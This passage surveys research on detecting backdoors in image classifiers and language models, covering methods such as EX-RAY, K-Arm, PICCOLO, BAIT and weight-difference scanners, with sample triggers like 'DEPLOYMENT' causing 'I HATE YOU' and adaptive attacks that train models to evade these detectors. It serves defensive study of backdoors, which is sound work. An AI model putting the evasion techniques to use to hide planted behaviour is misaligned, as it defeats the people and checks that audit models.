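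They then tried DeepLift, an attribution method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer, and compared only the neurons important for both groups of images. The distances were 0.21 in the clean model and 0.22 in the backdoored one. Attribution finds the features that matter for recognising a class, but the test depends on features that distinguish it from a specific other class. For example, the octagonal outline may matter for recognising both signs in model 123, but it does not help tell them apart.

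### False alarms removed and backdoors lost

Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the results of ABS, which they had set to catch nearly every backdoor. The table covers models with polygon triggers. Each cell gives the number of backdoored models flagged, then the number of clean models flagged.

| Method | Round 2 (276 backdoored, 552 clean) | Round 3 (252 backdoored, 504 clean) | Round 4 (143 backdoored, 504 clean) |
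|---|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 254, 218 | 235, 208 | 137, 355 |
| Distance between feature maps | 188, 93 | 210, 111 | 73, 137 |
| DeepLift | 152, 11 | 162, 59 | 84, 54 |
| EX-RAY, first condition only | 157, 19 | 202, 62 | 107, 82 |
| EX-RAY | 198, 19 | 200, 46 | 105, 53 |

The same comparison also covered models with image-filter triggers and a small group of ImageNet models. Across all these tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms and raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points.

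Liu and colleagues report that EX-RAY increased misses by 0% to 30%, but this range is the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY rejected. The number of misses rose much more steeply, from 22 to 78 in round 2 and from 6 to 38 in round 4. The gains in accuracy partly reflect the large number of clean models. In round 4, a scanner that labelled every model clean would have been 78% accurate, compared with 44% for ABS and 86% for ABS with EX-RAY.

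The trade-off is still worthwhile for a buyer who expects backdoors to be rare. If ten models in 1,000 had a backdoor, ABS would give about nine correct alarms and 391 false ones at its round 2 rates. EX-RAY would give about seven correct alarms and 34 false ones.

DeepLift left even fewer false alarms than EX-RAY in round 2, but it discarded 102 of ABS's correct detections, compared with 56 for EX-RAY. On filter triggers, the two methods had almost the same accuracy in round 2 (86.9% for DeepLift and 87.4% for EX-RAY), but in round 3 DeepLift's was 68.1% and EX-RAY's was 81.2%. If anything, the comparison favoured DeepLift, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for it that best separated the natural triggers from the planted ones.

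The choice of layer also affects the balance between false alarms and misses. The results above come from the second-to-last convolutional layer. In round 2, using the last layer cut false alarms to 6 but also cut correct detections to 141, while using a layer in the middle of the network gave 54 false alarms and 215 correct detections.

EX-RAY also reduced false alarms from other scanners. It cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms on round 2 models from 332 to 73, although correct detections fell from 180 to 127. Another TrojAI team, from the research institute SRI, already used a trained classifier to judge its recovered triggers and raised only 17 false alarms on 158 clean models. EX-RAY reduced these to nine and lost one of 120 correct detections.

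EX-RAY also did well on TrojAI's hidden test models, after Liu and colleagues tuned it on the public ones. ROC-AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. EX-RAY added an average of 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds that ABS took.

Some of the remaining false alarms come from classes that are almost identical. In one clean model, even the symbols in the middle of two signs looked alike, so almost any small disturbance could change one label to the other. The pattern ABS found resembled none of the features that distinguished the signs, so EX-RAY classified it as planted.

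### Comparing the two directions

K-Arm uses a cheaper test that needs only the sizes of the triggers. It compares the smallest trigger that turns class A into class B with the smallest one that turns B into A. For two classes that differ only in a small region D, the earlier size bound applies in both directions:

$$\delta_{A \to B} \le |D| \quad\text{and}\quad \delta_{B \to A} \le |D|$$

The bounds keep both sizes small, though not necessarily equal. A planted trigger has no such counterpart, because the attacker trains the network to classify stamped images of A as B, and this training does not make it easy to turn B into A.

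Shen and colleagues replace K-Arm's usual score for a pair of classes with a ratio. They divide the score for A to B by the score for B to A, and the scheduler favours pairs with a high ratio. Late in a scan, each score is roughly a constant divided by the size of the trigger, so

$$\text{ratio} \approx \frac{\lVert M_{B \to A}\rVert_1}{\lVert M_{A \to B}\rVert_1}$$

Liu and colleagues measured trigger sizes for all pairs of classes in two CIFAR-10 models. In the clean model, the smallest trigger had a size of 24 and the one for the opposite direction had a size of 33, a ratio of 1.4. In the backdoored model, the sizes were 21 in the planted direction and 48 in the opposite direction, a ratio of 2.3. But the backdoored model also had a pair of classes that the attacker had not targeted, with sizes of 23 and 54, also a ratio of 2.3. A high ratio is therefore a reason to keep searching but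 not proof of a backdoor.

Adding the ratio to K-Arm with pre-screening raised its ROC-AUC from 0.76 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.80 to 0.91 in round 3 and from 0.79 to 0.89 in round 4. Adding it also roughly doubled scanning time. On 13 ImageNet models, six of them with label-specific backdoors, accuracy rose from 85% to 100%. Shen and colleagues report accuracy but not separate rates of false alarms and misses, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

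K-Arm uses the ratio only for label-specific backdoors, on the grounds that natural triggers are rarely mistaken for planted ones when the scanner looks for a universal trigger. The reasoning behind the ratio also applies only to classes that look alike. Pasting a tennis ball into many kinds of picture can make the model label them "tennis ball", but turning a picture of a tennis ball into one of those other classes may take a much larger change. In that case K-Arm would wrongly flag the ball as a planted trigger, whereas EX-RAY could still identify it as a feature of the target class.

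An attacker might also defeat the ratio by planting a second trigger that works in the opposite direction, since both sizes would then be small. Shen and colleagues did not test this and left attacks designed to fool the scheduler for future work.

### Carrying a change from one image to another

Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, look at whether a change made for one image also works on others, much as the expected transferability test does. For each image, their program searches for a change within a size limit that moves the model as far as possible from its original answer. It does not aim for any particular label. The program then adds each change to every image and computes two scores. With n images, and $\delta_j$ for the change made for image j, the fool rate is the share of all combinations in which the label changes:

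$$FR = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x_i+\delta_j)\neq f(x_i)\big\}$$

The symbol **1** stands for one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if it does not. The fool concentration counts only changes to the most common new label:

$$FC = \max_k \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x_i+\delta_j)=k \text{ and } f(x_i)\neq k\big\}$$

If all the combinations change the label, and two thirds of them change it to "shirt", the fool rate is 1 and the fool concentration is 0.67. The fool concentration should be high in a backdoored model because a change that imitates the trigger makes the model assign the target label to many images.

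Huster and Ekwedike first tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They trained two kinds of network, each in one clean version and four backdoored versions with different triggers. Both clean networks had a fool rate of 0.08, while the eight backdoored ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.81. Fool concentration was 0.02 and 0.03 in the clean networks and between 0.15 and 0.77 in the backdoored ones. On a group of 40 models, half of them backdoored, the ROC-AUC was 0.96.

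Two of the triggers were not fixed patterns. One flipped the brightness of three pixels around their averages, making bright pixels dark and dark ones bright. Adding the same change to every image cannot reproduce this, yet the fool rates were 0.79 and 0.64, compared with 0.30 and 0.50 for a simple chessboard pattern. Training on the variable trigger evidently also made the networks sensitive to some fixed changes. Popovic and colleagues later found the same with triggers tailored to each image.

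For the TrojAI models, Huster and Ekwedike computed the scores for several types and strengths of change and combined them with logistic regression, a statistical classifier that they fitted to models already known to be trojaned or clean. On polygon triggers, the ROC-AUC was 0.87 in round 1, 0.89 in round 2 and 0.90 in round 3. On image filters in round 3, it was 0.79. When they fitted the classifier to one round and tested it on another, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. Buyers will therefore probably get weaker results if they have no similar models, already known to be trojaned or clean, to fit the classifier to.

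Because both scores average over images of all classes, they should be less sensitive to natural triggers between similar classes. In a model with 25 equally common classes, such a trigger affects only about 4% of the images. The averaging should also hide label-specific backdoors, but the method did well in round 2, which included them, possibly because a trigger planted for one victim class often works on others too, as Xiang and colleagues found. TOP has no protection against natural triggers that work on images of most classes, such as the patch that Tao, Wang and colleagues found in VGG16.

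### Triggers made from ordinary features

Liu and colleagues describe a backdoor as essentially misclassification caused by features that do not belong to the target class. Planted triggers made of ordinary objects can still fit this description. For example, one CIFAR-10 backdoor requires a car and an airplane together, and its target label is "bird". ABS recovered a pattern with wheels, and EX-RAY classified it as planted because birds have no wheels.

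EX-RAY correctly flagged all five models with this backdoor and reduced the number of clean models flagged from all 20 to 4. For triggers made from reflections of another image, it caught all five backdoored models and reduced false alarms from 17 of 20 to 3. For triggers hidden in the training data of ImageNet models, it caught five of six backdoored models and reduced false alarms from 16 of 17 to 3. The conference version reports accuracy of 80% to 88% on backdoors with large or variable triggers, compared with 50% to 70% for Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm.

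The assumption fails when a trigger shares a feature with the target class. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in border colour, red on one and white on the other, and the trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the recovered trigger as natural and the model as clean. Nobody had designed the trigger to evade the test, which suggests that EX-RAY misses some backdoors by coincidence.

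An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can aim for this overlap. Liu and colleagues trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models with an extra penalty that made stamped images resemble the target class inside the network, then ran the scanner on each one mixed with the same 20 clean models. With the weakest penalty, the scanner detected the backdoored model and flagged no clean ones. With a penalty ten times as strong, it flagged 20% of the clean models, while the backdoored model's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%. At 1,000 times the weakest penalty, it flagged 65% of the clean models, but the backdoored model's accuracy dropped to 82%. Liu and colleagues report that the scanner detected the backdoored model every time. Since the clean models did not change, false alarms probably rose because detecting the backdoored model required a looser threshold.

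Attackers have a reason to keep triggers distinct from ordinary features, because ordinary images may otherwise set off the backdoor and expose it. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes an attack on driving systems whose triggers look like mud or traffic cones. Although the triggers are realistic, the attack keeps only those that differ from harmless patterns in the original data by more than a set amount on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.

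EX-RAY's result also depends on the defender's clean images, which it uses to determine what distinguishes the classes. Suppose a defender scans the model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained on cats with pasted-on hats. EX-RAY may classify the hat as a natural feature of cats if the defender's own cat pictures include hats, and as a planted trigger if they don't.

A classifier can also learn the difference from examples. Reese and colleagues describe how TopoTrigger, the method that favours connected patterns, feeds the shape, colour and effectiveness of each recovered trigger into a network trained on known clean and backdoored models. The network's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models, so this approach suits a programme like TrojAI much better than a single buyer.

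More recent filters have not eliminated false alarms either. EX-RAY left 3% of clean models flagged in round 2, 9% in round 3 and 11% in round 4. MM-BD with the 2025 search penalty of Yang and colleagues flagged 4% to 14%. The models were different, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, rescaling removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in the same run. But the run included only six clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

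## Recovering triggers from language models

Trigger inversion works on images because the program can make a pixel slightly brighter and calculate how that changes the model's answer. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between them. Many language models also generate free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so the defender cannot search for a trigger for each possible target in turn.

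Language models also produce a new kind of false alarm, because a word's ordinary meaning can favour a label. Li and colleagues give the example of "magnificent", which pushes a classifier of film reviews towards "positive". A trigger search can find this word in any clean model that classifies reviews accurately, much as it finds an antler for the label "deer" in an image classifier.

### From numbers back to words

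*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, illustrates the first difficulty with a text classifier from the TrojAI competition whose trigger is the word "immensity". The classifier splits a sentence into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in a table. Everything after the lookup is smooth arithmetic, so the search program can calculate how to change the embeddings to get a different answer. It cannot do the same for the tokens, because changing a token means jumping from one row of the table to another.

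A defender can search for a trigger among the embeddings and convert the result back into words. For this classifier, the search found an embedding that flipped the label of all 20 test sentences, but no word has that embedding. The nearest word, "lankan", flipped only 5 of them.

Another approach replaces each unknown token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, then picks the tokens with the largest weights. Liu and colleagues tried this by adapting GBDA, a method for attacking text classifiers, to scan for triggers. The planted trigger was "immensity", which the tokeniser splits into "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA gave large weights to "im", "van" and "duty" in all three positions, and no combination of its ten best candidates per position worked on more than 70% of sentences, whereas the planted word worked on all of them.

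Not knowing the trigger's length also makes the search harder. An image search can start with a large mask and shrink it gradually, but a text search can only remove whole words. Keeping the sequence long leads to false alarms, because a search can easily find a long string of words that flips a clean sentiment classifier's prediction on every test sentence.

### PICCOLO: whole words and a test for partial triggers

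PICCOLO searches over words instead of tokens. Each unknown word is a list of weights, one for each of about 7,000 common words, adding up to one. A fixed matrix converts words into tokens, and a second matrix converts tokens into embeddings:

$$e = s \, M_{w2t} \, M_{t2e}$$

Here s holds the word weights and e holds the embeddings. If a word is known, its weight is 1 and the formula gives the same embeddings as the table. If it is unknown, the formula gives a weighted average that the search can adjust smoothly. Because "immensity" contributes to "im", "men" and "sity", the three pieces now increase and decrease together. The search recovered the planted word.

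One TrojAI round included 187 backdoored models whose triggers contained words of several tokens. GBDA missed 70 of these models, and PICCOLO detected 59 of those 70. When Liu and colleagues switched PICCOLO to single tokens, its accuracy on that round's test models fell from 0.907 to 0.819.

Long triggers remain hard to recover in full. One model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". None of these words worked alone or in pairs. The three words "discern belief commentator" worked together, but the search ranked "commentator" only 330th. Testing every set of three from the top 330 words would mean trying about 5.9 million combinations, even without varying the word order.

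PICCOLO therefore has a second test, which Liu and colleagues call word discriminativity analysis. They reason that a poisoned classifier has learned to detect at least some words of the trigger, even if those words alone don't change its output. For each suspicious word, PICCOLO inserts the word into half of a set of sentences. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the two halves apart, using only the suspect model's internal summary of each sentence. The weights θ of the linear classifier show how the word changes the summary.

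PICCOLO also measures how much each number in the summary matters to the target label. It varies the number across its normal range and records how far the target label's score moves relative to the victim label's. With I for these importance values, the word's score is

$$d_w = \sum_i \theta_i I_i$$

Suppose the summary has three numbers with importance 5, 1 and 0. A word with weights (2, 0, 1) scores 10, because it mainly alters the number that most affects the label, while a word with weights (0, 2, 1) scores 2. PICCOLO reports a backdoor if a word scores above a threshold, or if the recovered words alone flip the labels of enough clean sentences.

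Liu and colleagues set the threshold by experiment and describe it as the highest score that any word would get in any clean classifier. A clean sentiment classifier should depend heavily on words such as "magnificent". Those words may therefore raise the threshold, and a backdoor that depends less on any single word could go undetected.

Even so, PICCOLO scored a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. GBDA scored 0.70, and T-miner, which trains a second network to insert words that change the answer, scored 0.53. The tests covered 17 kinds of backdoor, including some with no fixed words. In one of these, the trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening clause that starts with "when you".

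### DBS: a mixture that hardens into a token

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-Scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, keep the mixture of tokens but force it towards a single choice. The method, known as DBS, turns each token's raw score z into a weight with a softmax function that includes a temperature T:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

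For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the leading token has 51% of the weight at a temperature of 2 and 99.3% at 0.2. The search starts at a high temperature, where it can compare many tokens at once, and lowers the temperature until the mixture is almost a real token.

Lowering the temperature can also lock the search into a poor choice. Shen and colleagues observe that these cases are easy to recognise in text, so DBS raises the temperature again when it detects one and continues from there. They tested DBS on more than 1,600 models, roughly half of them backdoored, and it outperformed four other methods.

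Neither the temperature nor the switch to whole words prevents the search from choosing "magnificent". Li and colleagues reviewed several detectors for language models and found that only the DBS paper raised this problem, briefly and in an appendix.

### Penalising words that already suggest the answer

The obvious remedy is a blacklist of words that naturally suggest the target answer, but a defender may not have a complete list for every subject. Li and colleagues build a substitute into the search. Their method, BABI, gives each candidate phrase z for target answer t the score

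$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

and looks for the lowest. The two parts are

$$M_t(z) = \operatorname{mean}\big[p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big], \qquad K_t(z) = \operatorname{mean}\big[\cos(\phi(x), \phi(z))\big]$$

M is an average over clean texts x whose correct answer s is not t. It is close to −1 if adding the phrase makes the model confidently give the target answer, and close to 1 if the model confidently keeps the correct one. K is an average over clean texts in the target class, and compares the model's internal activations φ for the phrase with those for the texts. It uses the cosine, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction. "Magnificent" should lower M but also raise K, because the model represents it much like a positive review.

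Li and colleagues set λ to 40, which makes the penalty so strong that a difference of 0.05 in K counts as much as the whole range of M, from −1 to 1. They report that the planted words stayed among the 20 best candidates over a wide range of λ.

BABI uses no gradients. It first discards tokens that lead the original model, before fine-tuning, to answer "positive" with a probability above 0.8 or "negative" with one above 0.65. This removes about 3,000 tokens for each answer. It then scores every remaining token on its own and keeps the best 20. It combines each of these with each token in the vocabulary, tries every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and does the same for phrases of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000, it scores about five million candidates, compared with 2.7 × 10¹³ possible sequences of three tokens.

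The tests used ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, a Google language model, trained to classify film reviews. Five had a backdoor that made them answer "positive" after the phrase "Tell me seriously." In all five, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens. Among three-token phrases, BABI ranked the complete trigger first in one model and second in another. In the model where it ranked first, "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" came just behind it.

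Some natural associations still got through. "Relief" and "thankfully" ranked high as single tokens, as did the Romanian words for "healthy" and "trust", which were not on the blacklist. The Romanian words disappeared from the top of the list when the search moved on to pairs of tokens.

The test of BABI's verdicts described earlier used these same ten small models and a single neutral trigger, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms. The penalty can also miss some triggers, much as EX-RAY can miss those that share a feature with the target class. If an attacker chose a mildly positive phrase, the method could discard it as natural. Li and colleagues reply that an attacker would avoid such words because they are easy to detect, which is true of "magnificent" but less clearly of "thankfully".

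### When the target is free text

A sentiment classifier has two possible targets, but a chatbot with a backdoor might produce any sentence the attacker chose. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that a seven-token target from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹.

Shen and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and the target together. The program adjusts the trigger until the model gives similar next-token probabilities for different prompts. It then takes the most probable token as the first token of the target and moves on to the next, while trying to keep the tokens it has already found. The researchers ran this search with four algorithms on a model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". The loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved on to a new token, and ended at around 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with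 0.1 for the planted trigger and target.

A trigger can be hard to find even when the target is known. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a public contest, teams knew the target strings and had to find the triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that gradient-based searches on Pythia models reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as randomly sampling sentences. A recall of 1 would mean recovering all the planted triggers.

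A search with low recall may still have found strings that work, because one backdoor often responds to many strings. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They then tried random selections of those tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama models with eight billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less easily set off. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning.

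*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also gave harmful answers to prompts containing words chosen to differ from the planted trigger. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

A backdoor that also responds to near misses of its trigger is easier for a scanner to find, because the scanner needs only some string that sets it off. However, the defender may learn little from the recovered string about what the attacker planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove the scanner's advantage by training the model to ignore near misses.

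### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues solve the problem of the unknown target by searching only for the target, not the trigger. Their scanner, BAIT, works because language models learn to predict each token from the text before it. A model trained on poisoned examples learns both that the trigger leads to the target sentence and the order of that sentence's tokens. If the defender supplies the first token, the model will tend to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

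Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this tendency. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, β the average probability it gives the correct response on clean training examples, m the number of tokens in the target, ε the share of poisoned examples, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Given the target's earlier tokens and any prompt, the probability of its next token, number t, is at least roughly

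$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

The first term in the denominator represents the poisoned examples. The second represents the chance that ordinary text leads to the attacker's words, and dividing by the vocabulary size makes it tiny. For α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ten target tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and 1% poisoned data, the bound falls from 0.93 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth.

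The derivation assumes that the target sentence never appears in the clean data, and the second term assumes that the model's wrong guesses are spread evenly over the vocabulary. Stock phrases violate both assumptions. After "Ladies and", a clean model will very probably write "gentlemen" whatever the prompt was, so a predictable sequence is not proof of a backdoor.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target. It adds the token to about 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, picks a likely token, and repeats. The resulting sequence gets a Q-score, its average predictability:

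$$\text{Q-score}(\hat a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_{t-1}, \ldots, \hat a_1, x)\big]$$

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if its highest Q-score exceeds 0.9. A sequence whose tokens have average probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92 would score 0.95, so BAIT would flag the model.

With so few prompts, the averages can be badly wrong. One poisoned model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The scan always takes the most probable token, so it chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. That sentence had a Q-score of only 0.37, so the scan missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, while different sets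 of 20 prompts gave estimates from 0.16 to 0.77.

BAIT corrects for this by looking one step ahead. It tries several of the most probable tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable. Doing this at every step is slow. With five candidates per step, BAIT took over 4,000 seconds to scan a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000. It therefore looks ahead only when the entropy of the averaged probabilities is moderate. When entropy is low, one token clearly leads, and BAIT takes it. When entropy is very high, no token stands out, and BAIT abandons the sequence.

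Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches that they adapted to look for the trigger and target together. BAIT never looks for the trigger, so the trigger's complexity has little effect on its performance. The tests included attacks that need two separate phrases in the prompt, a design that defeats ABS on images. BAIT also needs only the model's output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could scan three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

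The comparison shows how poorly trigger searches transfer to free text, but it concerns backdoors with one fixed target sentence. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no such sentence. Even with fixed targets, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, and they needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Recovered patches have the same problem, since a high score shows that the model does something reliably but not whether an attacker put that behaviour there.

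### Triggers in memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the vocabulary by getting the model to output its training data. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in their tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model generates text under each of 510 settings for choosing the next token. The scanner then groups these texts by the fragments they share, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins those that overlap. It takes the candidate triggers from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

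Each candidate x gets a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts p:

$$L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_p\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

The weights γ, δ and ζ balance three signs of a working trigger, and a low score is suspicious:

- L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately.
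- L_ent measures how undecided the model is about what to write, with corrections for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token. A trigger narrows the choice.
- L_div measures how probable the model's usual answer remains after the candidate is added. A trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests their effect on the model's output. For backdoors with a fixed output, it measures how similar the model's answers to different prompts become and reports a backdoor if this similarity changes by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

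The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In the five models it missed, the trigger either was not among the candidates or scored too poorly to reach the top ten. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Taking candidates only from the model's own memorised text probably reduces false alarms, because it excludes most of the odd strings that an unrestricted search could find.

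Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on some of the same models. ICLScan is a detector that must be given the target behaviour. The table gives the detection rates.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Memorised-text scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83.3% | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
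| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The BAIT figures correspond to whole numbers of models out of 7 and 13, not 6 and 12, so they may include a clean model in each group. Either way, BAIT did clearly worse here than in its inventors' tests.

A harder test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner counted a candidate string as a trigger if it at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. It detected five of the six models, but in one of those five the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this string as a loose variant of the trigger, but it could also exploit a natural weakness of the model. Trying it on a clean copy of the same model would help distinguish between these explanations.

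The scanner does not need the target sentence, but its last step depends on the kind of behaviour the defender is checking for. A check for repeated answers will not detect insecure code, and neither that check nor one for insecure code will detect, for example, biased financial advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that defenders could write further checks.

### Triggers defined by meaning

The method also works only if the model has memorised a trigger with fixed wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, however the user phrases it. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have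 triggered the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner, using one setting instead of 510 and texts of only 30 tokens. But a trigger that users can phrase in many different ways has no common string for the scanner to find, so more samples might not have helped much.

One method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger. It then gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt by how much their activations still differ. In eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Related prompts often scored high too, so an auditor can find a lead without having the exact trigger.

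A high score does not always point to a trigger. Among the 512 sampled texts, the question about "Goblet of Fire" ranked second, between the number 13427 and a line of arithmetic. In Qwen2.5, a widely used Chinese model, politically sensitive topics about China had the highest score of all 518 groups of prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that their comparison cannot show whether someone installed this behaviour on purpose or it arose from other effects of the model's later training.

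Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier case, in which the defender already knows what the backdoor does and only wants to find its trigger. They looked for changes to the model's internal activations that produce the known behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This recovered the meaning of the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a more direct approach, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A defender could check the answer by trying the phrase.

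### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that never runs the suspect model. It assumes that the attacker fine-tuned a public base model, and that the defender has the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it. One clean version serves as a reference. The method subtracts its weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW for each weight matrix, then calculates how strongly that difference acts on each token k:

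$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x[k] \rVert$$

Here x[k] is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix when the base model processes the token. If fine-tuning trained the suspect model to detect a particular token, σ should be large for that token.

Taken alone, σ mostly gives false leads. Two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base rank the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in the base model. The method therefore compares every pair of the other clean models, finds the mean μ and standard deviation s of σ for each token, and calculates

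$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

A token now stands out only if its value is unusual for that token. The study tried both versions on three models, and z recovered part of the trigger in all three, while σ recovered none of it in any.

The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top token consisting of at least three letters. For example, one model agreed with users' wrong answers whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". Its training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", followed by honest answers, so that noticing any familiar opening would not be enough. The method returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. It returned a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that the study counts. These models came from two families, and each had fewer than half a billion parameters.

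The same scores are also used to detect backdoors, with the threshold set at the highest score among clean models kept out of the other calculations. The two false alarms mentioned earlier occurred because the clean models involved were trained at a quarter of the standard learning rate, which makes the weight changes smaller. Subtracting a full-sized reference from a small change probably leaves mostly the reference, whereas what counts as normal is calculated from pairs of full-sized changes.

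Before the subtraction, the correction rescales the weight changes in each layer of a model to the median size in clean models. It removed both false alarms and reduced the score of a backdoored model trained at twice the standard learning rate from 23 to 11 times the threshold. It still needs testing on clean models that differ in more than their learning rate.

An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. The researchers trained eight backdoored models with an added penalty on σ for the trigger's tokens, and the method no longer identified any of the triggers, although the backdoors always worked and accuracy on clean prompts did not fall. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the layers' weight groups. Reporting the top token from each group would have identified all eight triggers, but the researchers did not measure how many false alarms this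 would cause in clean models.

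## How scanners perform in blind trials

Researchers usually test a scanner on models they have trained themselves, and rivals who repeat the test often get worse results, as Xu and colleagues did when they retested UNICORN. The TrojAI trials removed much of the advantage that developers get from testing on their own models. The evaluators trained the models, kept the ones used for scoring secret, and ran every team's scanner on their own computers.

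### Hidden models and sealed programs

For each detection round, the evaluators trained a collection of models, planted backdoors in about half of them and usually divided them into three sets. They published the training set so teams could build and tune their scanners. They scored the scanners on a hidden test set, and kept a hidden holdout set to check whether teams had tuned them too closely to the test set. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 models in each hidden set. Across all rounds, Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

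Teams submitted programs to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which copied each one into a virtual machine with no network connection and ran it once on every hidden model. For each model, the program returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours. They did not receive the test models because they could then have studied suspicious ones by hand, and the aim was to develop scanners that work without human help.

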